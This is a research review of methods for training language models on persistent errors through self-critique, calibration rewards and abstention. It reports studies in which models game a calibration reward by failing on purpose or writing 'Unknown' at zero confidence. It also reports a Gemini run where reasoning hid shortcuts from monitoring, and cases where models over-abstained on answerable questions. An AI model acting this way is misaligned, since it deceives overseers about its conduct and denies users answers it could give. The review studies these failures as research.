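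The other option is to produce more revisions from a better starting point. In *CATPO* (Singh, Dahiya and Goyal, 2026), a model builds a tree of partial solutions, each with several continuations. Other pipelines might discard a tree that ends in failure, but *CATPO* finds the earliest point at which every branch fails. The model critiques its own work there and adds four new continuations. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this restored some training signal in 88.1% of the failed trees.

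The figure looks better than it is because a tree counts as failed even if up to about 5% of its end points are right, so the model could already solve some of these questions occasionally. Singh and colleagues report that in the other 11.9% of trees, the critique identified the error but the new continuations made similar mistakes. They conclude that these problems are beyond the model's current ability, but four continuations are weak evidence for that. The training objective gives such trees almost no weight.

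### Learning from the criticism instead of the revision

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't need a successful revision, called SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In SDPO, the same model is both. The student sees only the question, while the self-teacher also sees feedback on the student's answer, such as an error message from a program that crashed.

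The self-teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's original answer and, at each position, computes how probable every possible next token is in light of the feedback. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of predictions:

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) ).

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, and y_<t is the answer up to position t. The symbol π_θ stands for the model's probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only if they are identical. Training adjusts the student's side of the comparison and holds the self-teacher's side fixed. The result is equivalent to giving each possible token its own advantage:

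A_t = log [ π_θ(token | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(token | x, y_<t) ].

Suppose each number in the first attempt at 47 × 86 is one token, and after "47 × 6 =" the student gives 272 a probability of 0.6. If the criticism lowers this to 0.15, the advantage of 272 is ln(0.15/0.6), or about −1.39. If the criticism also raises the probability of 282 from 0.1 to 0.5, the advantage of 282 is about +1.61. Training then shifts the model from 272 towards 282. The dropped carry in the second attempt doesn't affect this, because SDPO never uses the revision. SDPO can therefore train the model towards the correct answer using a persistent error to which Critique-GRPO would assign zeros.

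On 131 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Part of this success came from successful solutions, which an all-wrong group can't provide. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the self-teacher received that solution as well as the program output. Hübotter and colleagues tested the two kinds of feedback separately and together in runs of 60 training steps. Accuracy reached 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone and 48.3% with both. When every attempt has failed, only the program output is available, and training with that alone did no better than GRPO, though GRPO had a somewhat longer run.

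With SDPO, the model learns nothing from feedback that doesn't change its predictions. The student and self-teacher then assign each token the same probability, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and the advantage is log 1 = 0 for every token. This can happen when the feedback is only "incorrect". The low-entropy cases in *Feedback Friction*, where a model kept giving the same answer after seeing the feedback, probably come close to this.

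However, a criticism can change the model's predictions even when the second answer is also wrong. If a criticism raises the probability of a crucial step from 0.001 to 0.02, nearly every revision will still fail, but the advantage of that step is ln 20, or about 3. Repeated training could build on a shift of this size.

This seems to have happened in an experiment by Hübotter and colleagues. They took 19 programming problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 50% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts, and applied SDPO to each problem separately, updating the weights after every 16 attempts. At the start, all of the self-teacher's own attempts failed on 78% of the problems. Even so, on the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for fresh attempts without training and 35.6% for a running conversation with feedback. SDPO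 also solved one problem, after 321 attempts, that neither of the other methods solved.

This is the best evidence that a model can learn a correct solution from cases where criticism has so far failed, but it has a selection effect because Hübotter and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of the methods solved. The feedback was also accurate and specific because it came from real program runs. The approach also depends on the model being able to use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

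### Whether the signal falls on the mistake

A signal at every token is useful only if it is strongest where the reasoning goes wrong. Maniparambil and colleagues tested whether it is, using logic puzzles and competition mathematics. They collected wrong answers from three models and used a grader model and two judge models to mark the sentences where the reasoning went wrong. Each model then acted as self-teacher for its own wrong answers, given either a reference solution or a written critique of the answer.

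They compared the 20 tokens after the first marked error with stretches of sound reasoning earlier in the same answer, and calculated two scores. The first measures how much more the self-teacher's predictions shift at the error than elsewhere, and should be positive. The second measures the change in the probability of the student's text at the error, and should be negative, because a self-teacher that has detected the mistake should assign the faulty continuation a lower probability. Both scores are in units of the normal variation within the answer, and zero means no reaction specific to the error. The table gives the two scores in that order for the smallest and largest models.

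| Model | Help in view | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reference solution | −0.17, +0.11 | +0.14, −0.14 | +0.07, +0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75, −0.62 | +0.99, −0.90 | +0.78, −0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Its own critique | +0.16, −0.07 | +0.25, −0.14 | +0.18, −0.07 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | Reference solution | +0.09, −0.41 | +0.21, −0.09 | +0.15, −0.06 |
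| Olmo-3-32B-Think | Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.76, −0.43 | +0.96, −0.50 | +1.20, −0.62 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | Its own critique | +0.47, −0.01 | +0.54, −0.39 | +0.40, −0.42 |

Showing the self-teacher the reference solution barely changes the probability it assigns to the errors. On the harder mathematics, the reference even made Qwen3-1.7B's faulty text slightly more probable. The exception is Olmo-3-32B-Think on logic puzzles, where the reference's effect (−0.41) matches that of a critique. A critique by GPT-5.2 clearly lowers the probability of the errors on every task.

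GPT-5.2 had the same kind of reference solution when it wrote its critiques, so the difference doesn't come from extra information about the right answer. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute it to search. To find a mistake, a model has to compare the answer with the reference step by step. It can do that while writing a critique, but not while only computing probabilities for existing text.

A strong critic located errors much better than the student did. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of wrong answers, depending on the task. Qwen3-1.7B, also given a reference solution, did so in 18% to 21% of its own wrong answers. In one logic puzzle, it listed five "errors" but labeled each of the five statements correct. In the table, larger models appear to be better at critiquing themselves, but even Olmo-3-32B-Think's own critiques produced only about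 half the shift that GPT-5.2's did, or less in the hardest mathematics.

Targeting the error more precisely did not clearly improve training, though. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. Adding a signal from critiques to GRPO raised accuracy by 5.5 points, and adding one from a self-teacher given the reference solution raised it by 5.8. It is unclear why the reference helped as much if it has so little effect at the errors. Combining the two signals raised accuracy 3.9 points above the reference signal alone, so the model may learn different things from them. The pipeline critiqued wrong answers only in groups that also contained a right one, so these gains are not evidence about persistent errors.

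Their evidence on all-wrong groups is a pilot with four logic puzzles, each of which Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed 64 times out of 64. In 30 steps of training, plain GRPO solved one puzzle by chance, and training with the model's own critiques solved two of the other three. Each method had a single run with one random seed, and luck could easily have produced the whole difference between them. If the training attempts were divided evenly, each puzzle got about 240. A puzzle that the model solves once in 200 attempts on average has a 73% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts and a 70% chance of being solved at least once in 240.

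### Other ways to supply a lesson

Song and colleagues also trained a model to predict the criticism from the question and its own failed answer. This works whether or not a revision succeeds, because the criticism is the target text. On one kind of logic puzzle, Llama-3.1-8B answered 37.3% correctly on the first try after GRPO, 80.2% after training on revised answers as well, and 88.0% after training to predict criticism. On the MATH-500 test, the figures were much closer, at 52.6%, 54.8% and 56.7%.

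When an error persists, the model therefore learns what is wrong with its answer rather than the correct solution itself, which it reaches only if that knowledge carries over to its next attempt. The results suggest that it often does, but they combine all the training questions, so they don't show what happened on those where revision failed.

A stronger model can also supply the solution directly. In the comparison where Critique-GRPO did badly, fine-tuning on a stronger teacher's solutions raised Qwen3-1.7B from 34.07% to 46.74%. Having the teacher score the student's own answers token by token reached 50.08%. But the teacher often failed to recover from the student's mistakes. On problems it usually solved, its success rate fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it had to continue from late in a student's wrong answer. Of those late continuations, 35% ended in the student's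 wrong result.

In CriticOPD, the remedy proposed there, the teacher first writes a critique. The student then rewrites its answer from the last error onwards, and the teacher scores the rewrite with the critique in view. This raised the average to 54.65%. The method trains on the rewrite even if its final answer is wrong, so the student still gets a training signal when an error persists.

In the same study, feedback that contained the right answer but no critique gave an average of 48.67%, lower than no feedback. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* suggests that the student then learns to state answers without the reasoning that leads to them. A critique without the right answer gave 53.72%, nearly as high as the two together. This fits the rescue experiment of Zhang and colleagues, in which adding the right answer to the feedback "incorrect" made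 almost no difference. The reasoning therefore matters more than the final answer if the model is to learn the correct solution.

Song and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a teacher, and that human solutions are expensive. They also note that when a worked solution exists, some methods reveal only the first part and let the model finish it.

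For example, suppose a problem takes six steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem in 1 attempt out of 64, and a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 12% of the time. Given the first four steps, it succeeds in one attempt out of four, and about 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. The reward then trains only the steps the model wrote itself, so the developer has to gradually shorten the given part until the model can get the first steps right too.

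### The risk of teaching unfamiliar facts

An older finding counts against teaching the correct answer in every case. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on factual questions and varied how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early prevented much of this decline in accuracy.

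The finding concerns supervised fine-tuning on answers someone else supplied. Most of the methods above train the model on text it wrote itself, which should disturb its other knowledge less. Hübotter and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained a model on programming problems and then tested it on instruction following, writing and general knowledge. Its average score fell from 43.5% before training to 41.4% with fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful solutions, and to 42.4% with SDPO, which uses the student's own answers. The difference is small, and none of the tests measures how often the model states falsehoods.

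The kind of question probably matters more than the training method. A model that fails a multiplication problem has usually learned the rules, and corrected steps show it how to apply them. But a trivia question may have no steps to learn. If the model hasn't learned who wrote a certain book, the correct solution is just the missing name, and Gekhman and colleagues found that kind of training harmful.

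## The view that the model should learn to be less confident

A model that has never learned who wrote a certain book can still learn to doubt the name it gives. On this view, the model keeps answering such questions, and training teaches it to give a lower, more accurate probability to its answers. In the 47 × 86 example, the model might still answer 3,942, but with a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.9. A developer can teach this even when every attempt has failed, because it doesn't require a correct solution.

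The support for this view comes from training methods that reward calibration. Their designers had ordinary questions in mind and were responding to overconfidence, a side effect of the usual right-or-wrong reward, which doesn't depend on confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, although the trained model solved only about 40% of the problems.

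### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, written a, minus the Brier score:

R = a − (q − a)².

A right answer given with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected Brier score worked out earlier gives an expected reward of

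p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Here too, the best report is the true success rate, q = p. For a question that the model solves 20% of the time, reporting 0.2 earns 0.04 on average, reporting 0.9 earns −0.45, and reporting 0 earns 0. A model that reports q = p earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from equal shares of the questions, so that some were much harder than others. The model's expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary accuracy training and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively.

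A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. RLCR raised it from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model was still fairly poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even though its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on average.

The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues asked the accuracy-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the written analysis. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

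*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward of ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Honest reporting is again best, but near-certainty is much riskier than under the Brier penalty. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the logarithmic reward from −2.3 to −4.6, while the Brier penalty grows only from 0.81 to 0.98. The model writes its answer first, and training treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence stated after it. On TriviaQA, this reduced Llama-3-8B's calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

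### How a calibration reward can discourage effort

If a developer trains answers and confidence together but drops the reward for being right, the model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. On a question it has a 20% chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt earns −0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-3B was trained on four datasets with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all of them.

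Keeping the reward for correctness prevents this only if the calibration penalty isn't too heavy. Doubling the penalty changes the honest model's expected reward from p² to 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then gets more reward by failing on purpose on any question it would probably get wrong, and most persistent errors come from such questions.

Tan and colleagues saw this happen on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

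| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness with the normal Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness with a doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave about a sixth fewer right answers on easy questions and less than half as many on hard ones. By the end of training, models given this kind of faulty reward sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same penalty reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another.

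Even the normal penalty may reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR solved 32.8% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 40.0% for GRPO when both models also stated a confidence. The difference is about two problems out of 30, and the averages across five mathematics tests were much closer, at 56.5% and 57.4%. They argue that for an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration.

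Their own method, DCPO, gives the reasoning and answer the usual reward for correctness and separately rewards the confidence, q, with −|q − t|. The target t is a weighted average of the success rate of the whole group of answers and the score of the answer in question, which is 1 if correct and 0 if not. DCPO averaged 60.8% on the five tests, with a calibration error of 0.128 against 0.139 for RLCR.

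Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's reward is not a proper scoring rule. For a question with p = 0.2, equal weights and a group success rate of 0.2, the target is 0.6 after a right answer and 0.1 after a wrong one. Wrong answers are four times as common, so reporting 0.1 gives the smallest average distance from the targets, and the reward favours a confidence below the true 0.2. DCPO's advantage in calibration was also not reproduced when another team ran both methods. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured a calibration error on mathematics of 0.217 for DCPO and 0.159 for RLCR, although DCPO was again more accurate.

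### Training on failures alone

A calibration reward still provides a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose a group has eight wrong answers, four with a confidence of 0.9 and four with 0.3. RLCR gives them rewards of −0.81 and −0.09, which the GRPO formula turns into advantages of −1 and +1. The model learns to state lower confidence. But GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens, so training also makes the faulty reasoning in the four less confident answers more probable. DCPO avoids this by applying the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens.

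If a developer trains only on persistent errors, the correctness label a is 0 in every example. The RLCR reward is then always −q², where q is the model's reported confidence, so the best report is 0 whatever the question. DCPO's target is also 0 in every case. Such a set contains no examples from which the model could learn where to stop lowering its confidence.

If a model solves 20% of the questions in a class, reporting a confidence of 0.2 on each gives it an average Brier score of 0.16. A model that learned to report 0 would score 0.20, which is slightly worse but far better than the 0.65 of a model that always reports 0.9. A developer might accept that small loss if it were the only one. But the model also fails 10% of the questions in a class it solves 90% of the time, and those failures teach it to report 0 there too. In that class, moving from 0.9 to 0 worsens the average score from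 0.09 to 0.90.

A usable training set also needs similar questions that the model got right, in realistic proportions. For example, if the model answers 1,000 questions of a kind it gets right 20% of the time, its first answers will be right on about 200 and wrong on about 800. Suppose valid criticism then leads it to correct half of the 800. If the training set keeps the 200 right answers and the 400 persistent errors but drops the 400 corrected cases, a third of its first answers will be right, and the model would learn to report 33% confidence instead of 20%. The corrected cases therefore have to stay in the set, with their first answers counted as wrong.

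To learn how confident to be after a criticism, the model also needs examples in which it rightly defended its answer. Without them, the training may simply teach it to yield to criticism. If every criticism in the set is valid, every criticized answer is wrong, and the model should give no credence to any answer that someone disputes. Now suppose critics also wrongly attack 100 of the 200 right answers. Then 100 of the 900 criticized answers are right, and a model that can't judge the criticism should report a confidence of 0.11 in any criticized answer.

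With a suitable set, how much one persistent error should lower the model's confidence depends partly on how much the criticism helps. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving each question in half of the 20% class and no chance of solving the rest. After one failure on a question, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds falls from 20% to 15%. After a second failure, it falls to about 11% if the criticism gave no help. If the criticism raised the chance of solving a solvable question from 40% to 80%, the second failure is stronger evidence that the model can't solve the question, and the chance that a fresh, uncriticized attempt succeeds falls to about 4%.

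These figures describe a reasonable expectation about the question. As Damani and colleagues point out, the answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it, and the probability reflects the model's uncertainty about which it is. The model also has to recognise the kind of question it has trouble with. Otherwise the best it can do is report the average for the whole class of questions.

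The calibration methods described above avoid the selection problem because they train on ordinary questions, some of which the model gets right. Their results support rewarding calibration, but they don't show that persistent errors are good training data for calibration.

### What lower confidence would repair

Lower confidence probably wouldn't help a model correct more of its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its first answer did not consistently predict its resistance to feedback, and reporting 0.3 confidence instead of 0.9 after an answer doesn't change the model's next attempt.

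A good confidence score helps people who use the answers by showing which ones to check. Fan and colleagues ranked models' mathematics answers by confidence and kept the top half. Of those, 92.7% were right for a model trained with GRPO, 95.2% for one trained with RLCR, and 98.6% for their own method, CREDO. CREDO reserves two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and calculates the confidence from their relative probabilities rather than asking the model to print a number.

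Printed confidence scores tend to cluster on a few values, which makes them less useful for sorting answers. With DCPO, half of all answers to programming problems had the highest score, so a user who wanted to check all but the safest quarter could not have used the scores to identify that quarter.

Confidence scores can also improve accuracy when a model answers the same question several times. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer three times, with confidence 0.2 each time, and the right answer once, with confidence 0.7. A majority vote picks the wrong answer, but a vote weighted by confidence picks the right one, by 0.7 to 0.6. Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting did better than majority voting on average across seven datasets. Weighting can't help if none of the answers is right.

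Fan and colleagues also use confidence to decide which attempts the model should learn most from. A confident mistake or an unexpected success gets more weight in training than a result the model expected. In one set of runs, removing this weighting lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 72.1%. But the weight only multiplies the ordinary GRPO advantage, so it has no effect when every attempt in a group is wrong.

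### Whether calibration carries over to new subjects

A developer who trains a model on its persistent errors in mathematics would like it to be less overconfident about medicine too. The table shows expected calibration error on the training subject and on other subjects. The first four rows come from Damani and colleagues, and the last three from Bani-Harouni and colleagues.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After accuracy training | After calibration training |
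|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.35 | – | 0.02 |
| TriviaQA | Medical exam questions | 0.45 | – | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | Common-sense questions | 0.28 | – | 0.29 |

Some of the benefit carries over, but much less than the results on the training subject would suggest. An error of 0.21 means confidence and accuracy still differ by about 21 percentage points on average. Calibration error did not improve on the common-sense questions, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, so the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

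Fan and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration when a model trained on mathematics was tested on programming. The calibration error on programming problems was 0.228 after RLCR training on mathematics, compared with 0.075 after RLCR training on programming. There was hardly any loss in the other direction, where the error on mathematics was 0.170 after training on programming and 0.159 after training on mathematics.

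Training a model to express doubt can also make it hedge on questions it could answer. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained models on fill-in-the-blank factual questions and tested them on three other datasets. One of the methods they compared, R-Tuning, sorts the training questions by whether the model got them right, then uses supervised fine-tuning to teach it to express doubt on those it got wrong. With Llama-3-8B, the share of questions the model answered correctly and without hedging fell from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA and from 65.3% to 14.6% on science exam questions. The model seems to have learned to hedge in general instead of learning to recognize what it didn't know.

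An and Xu's method did much better, at 61.7% and 52.4%. The model answers each question ten times and labels every answer "sure" or "unsure". A "sure" label earns a reward if at least five of the ten answers share that answer's meaning, and an "unsure" label does if fewer do. A separate reward for accuracy is meant to stop the model from learning to give the same wrong answer every time.

But this confidence reward would fail on many persistent errors. In *Feedback Friction*, errors persisted most where a model kept giving the same answer. If all ten answers are the same wrong answer, the method rewards the model for saying it is sure, and the accuracy reward provides no correction because it is zero for all ten. Lowering confidence on these questions requires a confidence reward that depends on whether the answer is right, as in RLCR.

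### Stated doubt and acted-on doubt

A model's stated confidence can differ from the uncertainty in its token probabilities. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' accuracy-trained model had an AUROC of 0.50, so it carried no information about which answers were right. The average probability the model gave to its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Fan and colleagues found a similar gap in a GRPO-trained model. When they averaged over all the confidence digits the model might have output, instead of using the one it did output, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.86 without further training.

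Accuracy training can weaken these underlying signals too. In their study of abstention, Zhang and colleagues trained three models for accuracy and compared four ways of estimating confidence before and after training. Accuracy improved in every test, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the three estimates that needed no extra training often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the two Qwen models, these estimates mostly changed little.

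The fourth estimate came from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer is right. The probe still worked fairly well after Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model, which suggests that the internal activity still contained most of the information. Ma and colleagues were more pessimistic after a classifier did poorly on a GRPO-trained model, with an AUROC of 0.64 on AIME 2024. But their classifier used only statistics about the generated tokens, so its poor performance is weaker evidence about what the model's internal activity contains.

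A model may state its confidence accurately and still not act on it. Acting on doubt would mean, for example, that a model with a confidence of 0.3 in 3,942 goes back and checks the addition. *Rewarding Doubt* trains only the confidence number that follows a finished answer, so it doesn't reward checking. RLCR rewards the whole response and could in principle encourage checking, but Damani and colleagues report accuracy and calibration, neither of which shows whether doubt leads the model to check. They also found that outside HotpotQA, their model's confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 1, which makes them a poor basis for deciding what to do next.

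Training can also change a model's words more than its conduct. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then wrote about its shortcuts less openly, but did not necessarily take fewer. A penalty on stated confidence could similarly teach a model to report lower confidence while relying on its answers as much as before.

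The calibration studies above don't test for this, but a fairly simple experiment could. A model would answer 100 questions, state its confidence in each answer, and then choose 20 answers to recheck. If calibration training lowers its confidence in the answers it tends to get wrong, and it then rechecks more of them, the doubt is affecting what it does. If its stated confidence changes but it still picks the same answers to recheck, it has learned only to sound less certain.

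## The view that the model should learn to abstain

On this view, a persistent error should teach the model to say "I don't know" to that question and others like it. If a model is asked for 47 × 86 in training, a critic can reject 4,032 and then 3,942, but a user who asks the same question usually has no critic and takes the first answer. If the model tends to get a question wrong even with good advice, its unaided answer is probably wrong too, and in medicine or law it could do harm. The developer doesn't need a correct solution to train the model to abstain, because "I don't know" can be the target for every question.

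Ordinary training discourages abstention, because right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. Most leading benchmarks score this way, so Kalai and colleagues want them to stop penalizing abstention. They doubt that a few extra tests for falsehoods would change the incentive. Asking a model to answer only if it knows doesn't work well either. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday with that instruction, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

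Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often a model will state falsehoods after its first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A critic can reject a wrong date but can't offer reasoning that leads to the right one. Abstention looks most attractive for persistent errors of this kind.

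The studies below ask each question once, without criticism, so they provide only indirect evidence about persistent errors. They do train models on questions that the models get wrong, in some cases hundreds of times.

### Relabelling failures as "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a 2024 method that fine-tunes a model to express doubt on questions it got wrong, is a common baseline, but later studies implement it in different ways. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) samples 256 answers to each question and, if none is right, makes "I don't know" the target. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of abstention, keep the correct answer as the target for every question and add "I am unsure" if the model had got it wrong. This trains the model to state facts it didn't know, the kind of training that Gekhman and colleagues found harmful.

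Failing 256 times is much stronger evidence that the model can't answer a question than a persistent error is. A question the model solves on average once in 100 attempts has only about an 8% chance of going unsolved in 256. Relabelling after only two failures would teach the model to decline some questions it can often answer.

Even with the strict rule, training on one kind of question can make a model abstain on other kinds that it could answer. Wei and colleagues trained a model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and then tested it on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The model solved 83.0% of these problems before R-Tuning, but afterwards it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The losses An and Xu found with R-Tuning follow the same pattern. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by about 8 points, from 48.8% to 40.5%, on the kind of question used for training, and by 42 points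 on TriviaQA.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without a fixed list of questions to decline. TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' method, uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In the earlier example of seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", these rewards gave the abstention an advantage of +2.65.

If the group also contains a right answer, abstaining still has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is because abstaining earns 0, so its advantage is minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. Training therefore still pushes a model towards declining a question it solves only occasionally. Wei and colleagues describe all such groups as discouraging abstention, but under the formula this is true only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

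The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG when the model also received retrieved documents. Figures are percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The TruthRL model gave about 4 fewer right answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the model trained only for accuracy. Wei and colleagues also picked out difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, which are probably the closest thing in their study to persistent errors. The TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% of these and answered the rest wrongly, while the model trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of them wrongly.

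Wei and colleagues also tried to train the model more strongly to abstain on questions that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, giving +1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else, including a right answer. This didn't help. The average share of wrong answers over four datasets stayed at about 19%, and the margin of right answers over wrong ones shrank from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They attribute this to the list of failed questions going out of date as the model learns. A stored collection of persistent errors would have the same problem.

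### Adjusting for difficulty

TruthRL gives an abstention the same reward of 0 whether the model would have got the question right 45% of the time or never. Pan and colleagues designed TIAR to take difficulty into account. They estimate the chance of success from the group itself, counting only the attempts and leaving out the abstentions:

p̂ = n_right / (n_right + n_wrong).

By abstaining, the model avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂. The net value of abstaining is therefore

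(1 − p̂) − p̂ = 1 − 2p̂.

This is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

Using 1 − 2p̂ directly as the reward for abstaining also changes the advantages of other answers, because GRPO computes every advantage in a group from the same mean and standard deviation. On a hard question, a higher reward for abstaining raises the mean and so reduces the advantage of a rare right answer. When Pan and colleagues used this reward, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the plain rewards. TIAR therefore computes the advantages from the plain rewards first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ only to the advantage of each abstention.

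With one success in eight attempts, p̂ is 0.125 and the adjustment is +0.75. With no success in eight, it is +1. TIAR adjusts only abstentions, so it changes nothing when all eight answers in a group are attempts, and an all-wrong group still produces eight zeros. For this reason, each group in the table has "I don't know" in place of one wrong answer.

| Group of eight | p̂ | Adjustment | Abstention's advantage, before and after | Right answer's advantage | Each wrong answer's advantage |
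|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 6 wrong, 1 abstention | 0.14 | +0.71 | +0.90, +1.61 | +2.33 | −0.54 |
| 0 right, 7 wrong, 1 abstention | 0 | +1.00 | +2.65, +3.65 | – | −0.38 |

In the first group, the right answer still has the largest advantage, so training makes the model more likely both to solve the question and to decline it. In the second group, training can only make the model more likely to decline.

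The measured benefit of the adjustment is small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions and tested on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets with 31 subsets. TIAR had a better abstention score than the plain rewards on 17 of the 31 subsets, which could easily be luck. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the plain rewards. Each method had one training run, and the judge model that scored the answers had matched human labels only 82.3% of the time.

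AbstentionBench is also an imperfect guide to persistent errors. It tests whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. If a question has an answer, declining counts as a mistake, even if the model would have answered wrongly.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) builds the same distinction into its reward. One of its unanswerable problems is to find the value of x² + y when y is undefined. On such a problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing. On an answerable problem, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. Attempting an answerable problem therefore always earns more than abstaining, even when the answer is wrong. Most persistent errors are on problems that have a correct answer, so this reward would teach the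 model not to abstain on them.

### What teaching abstention can cost

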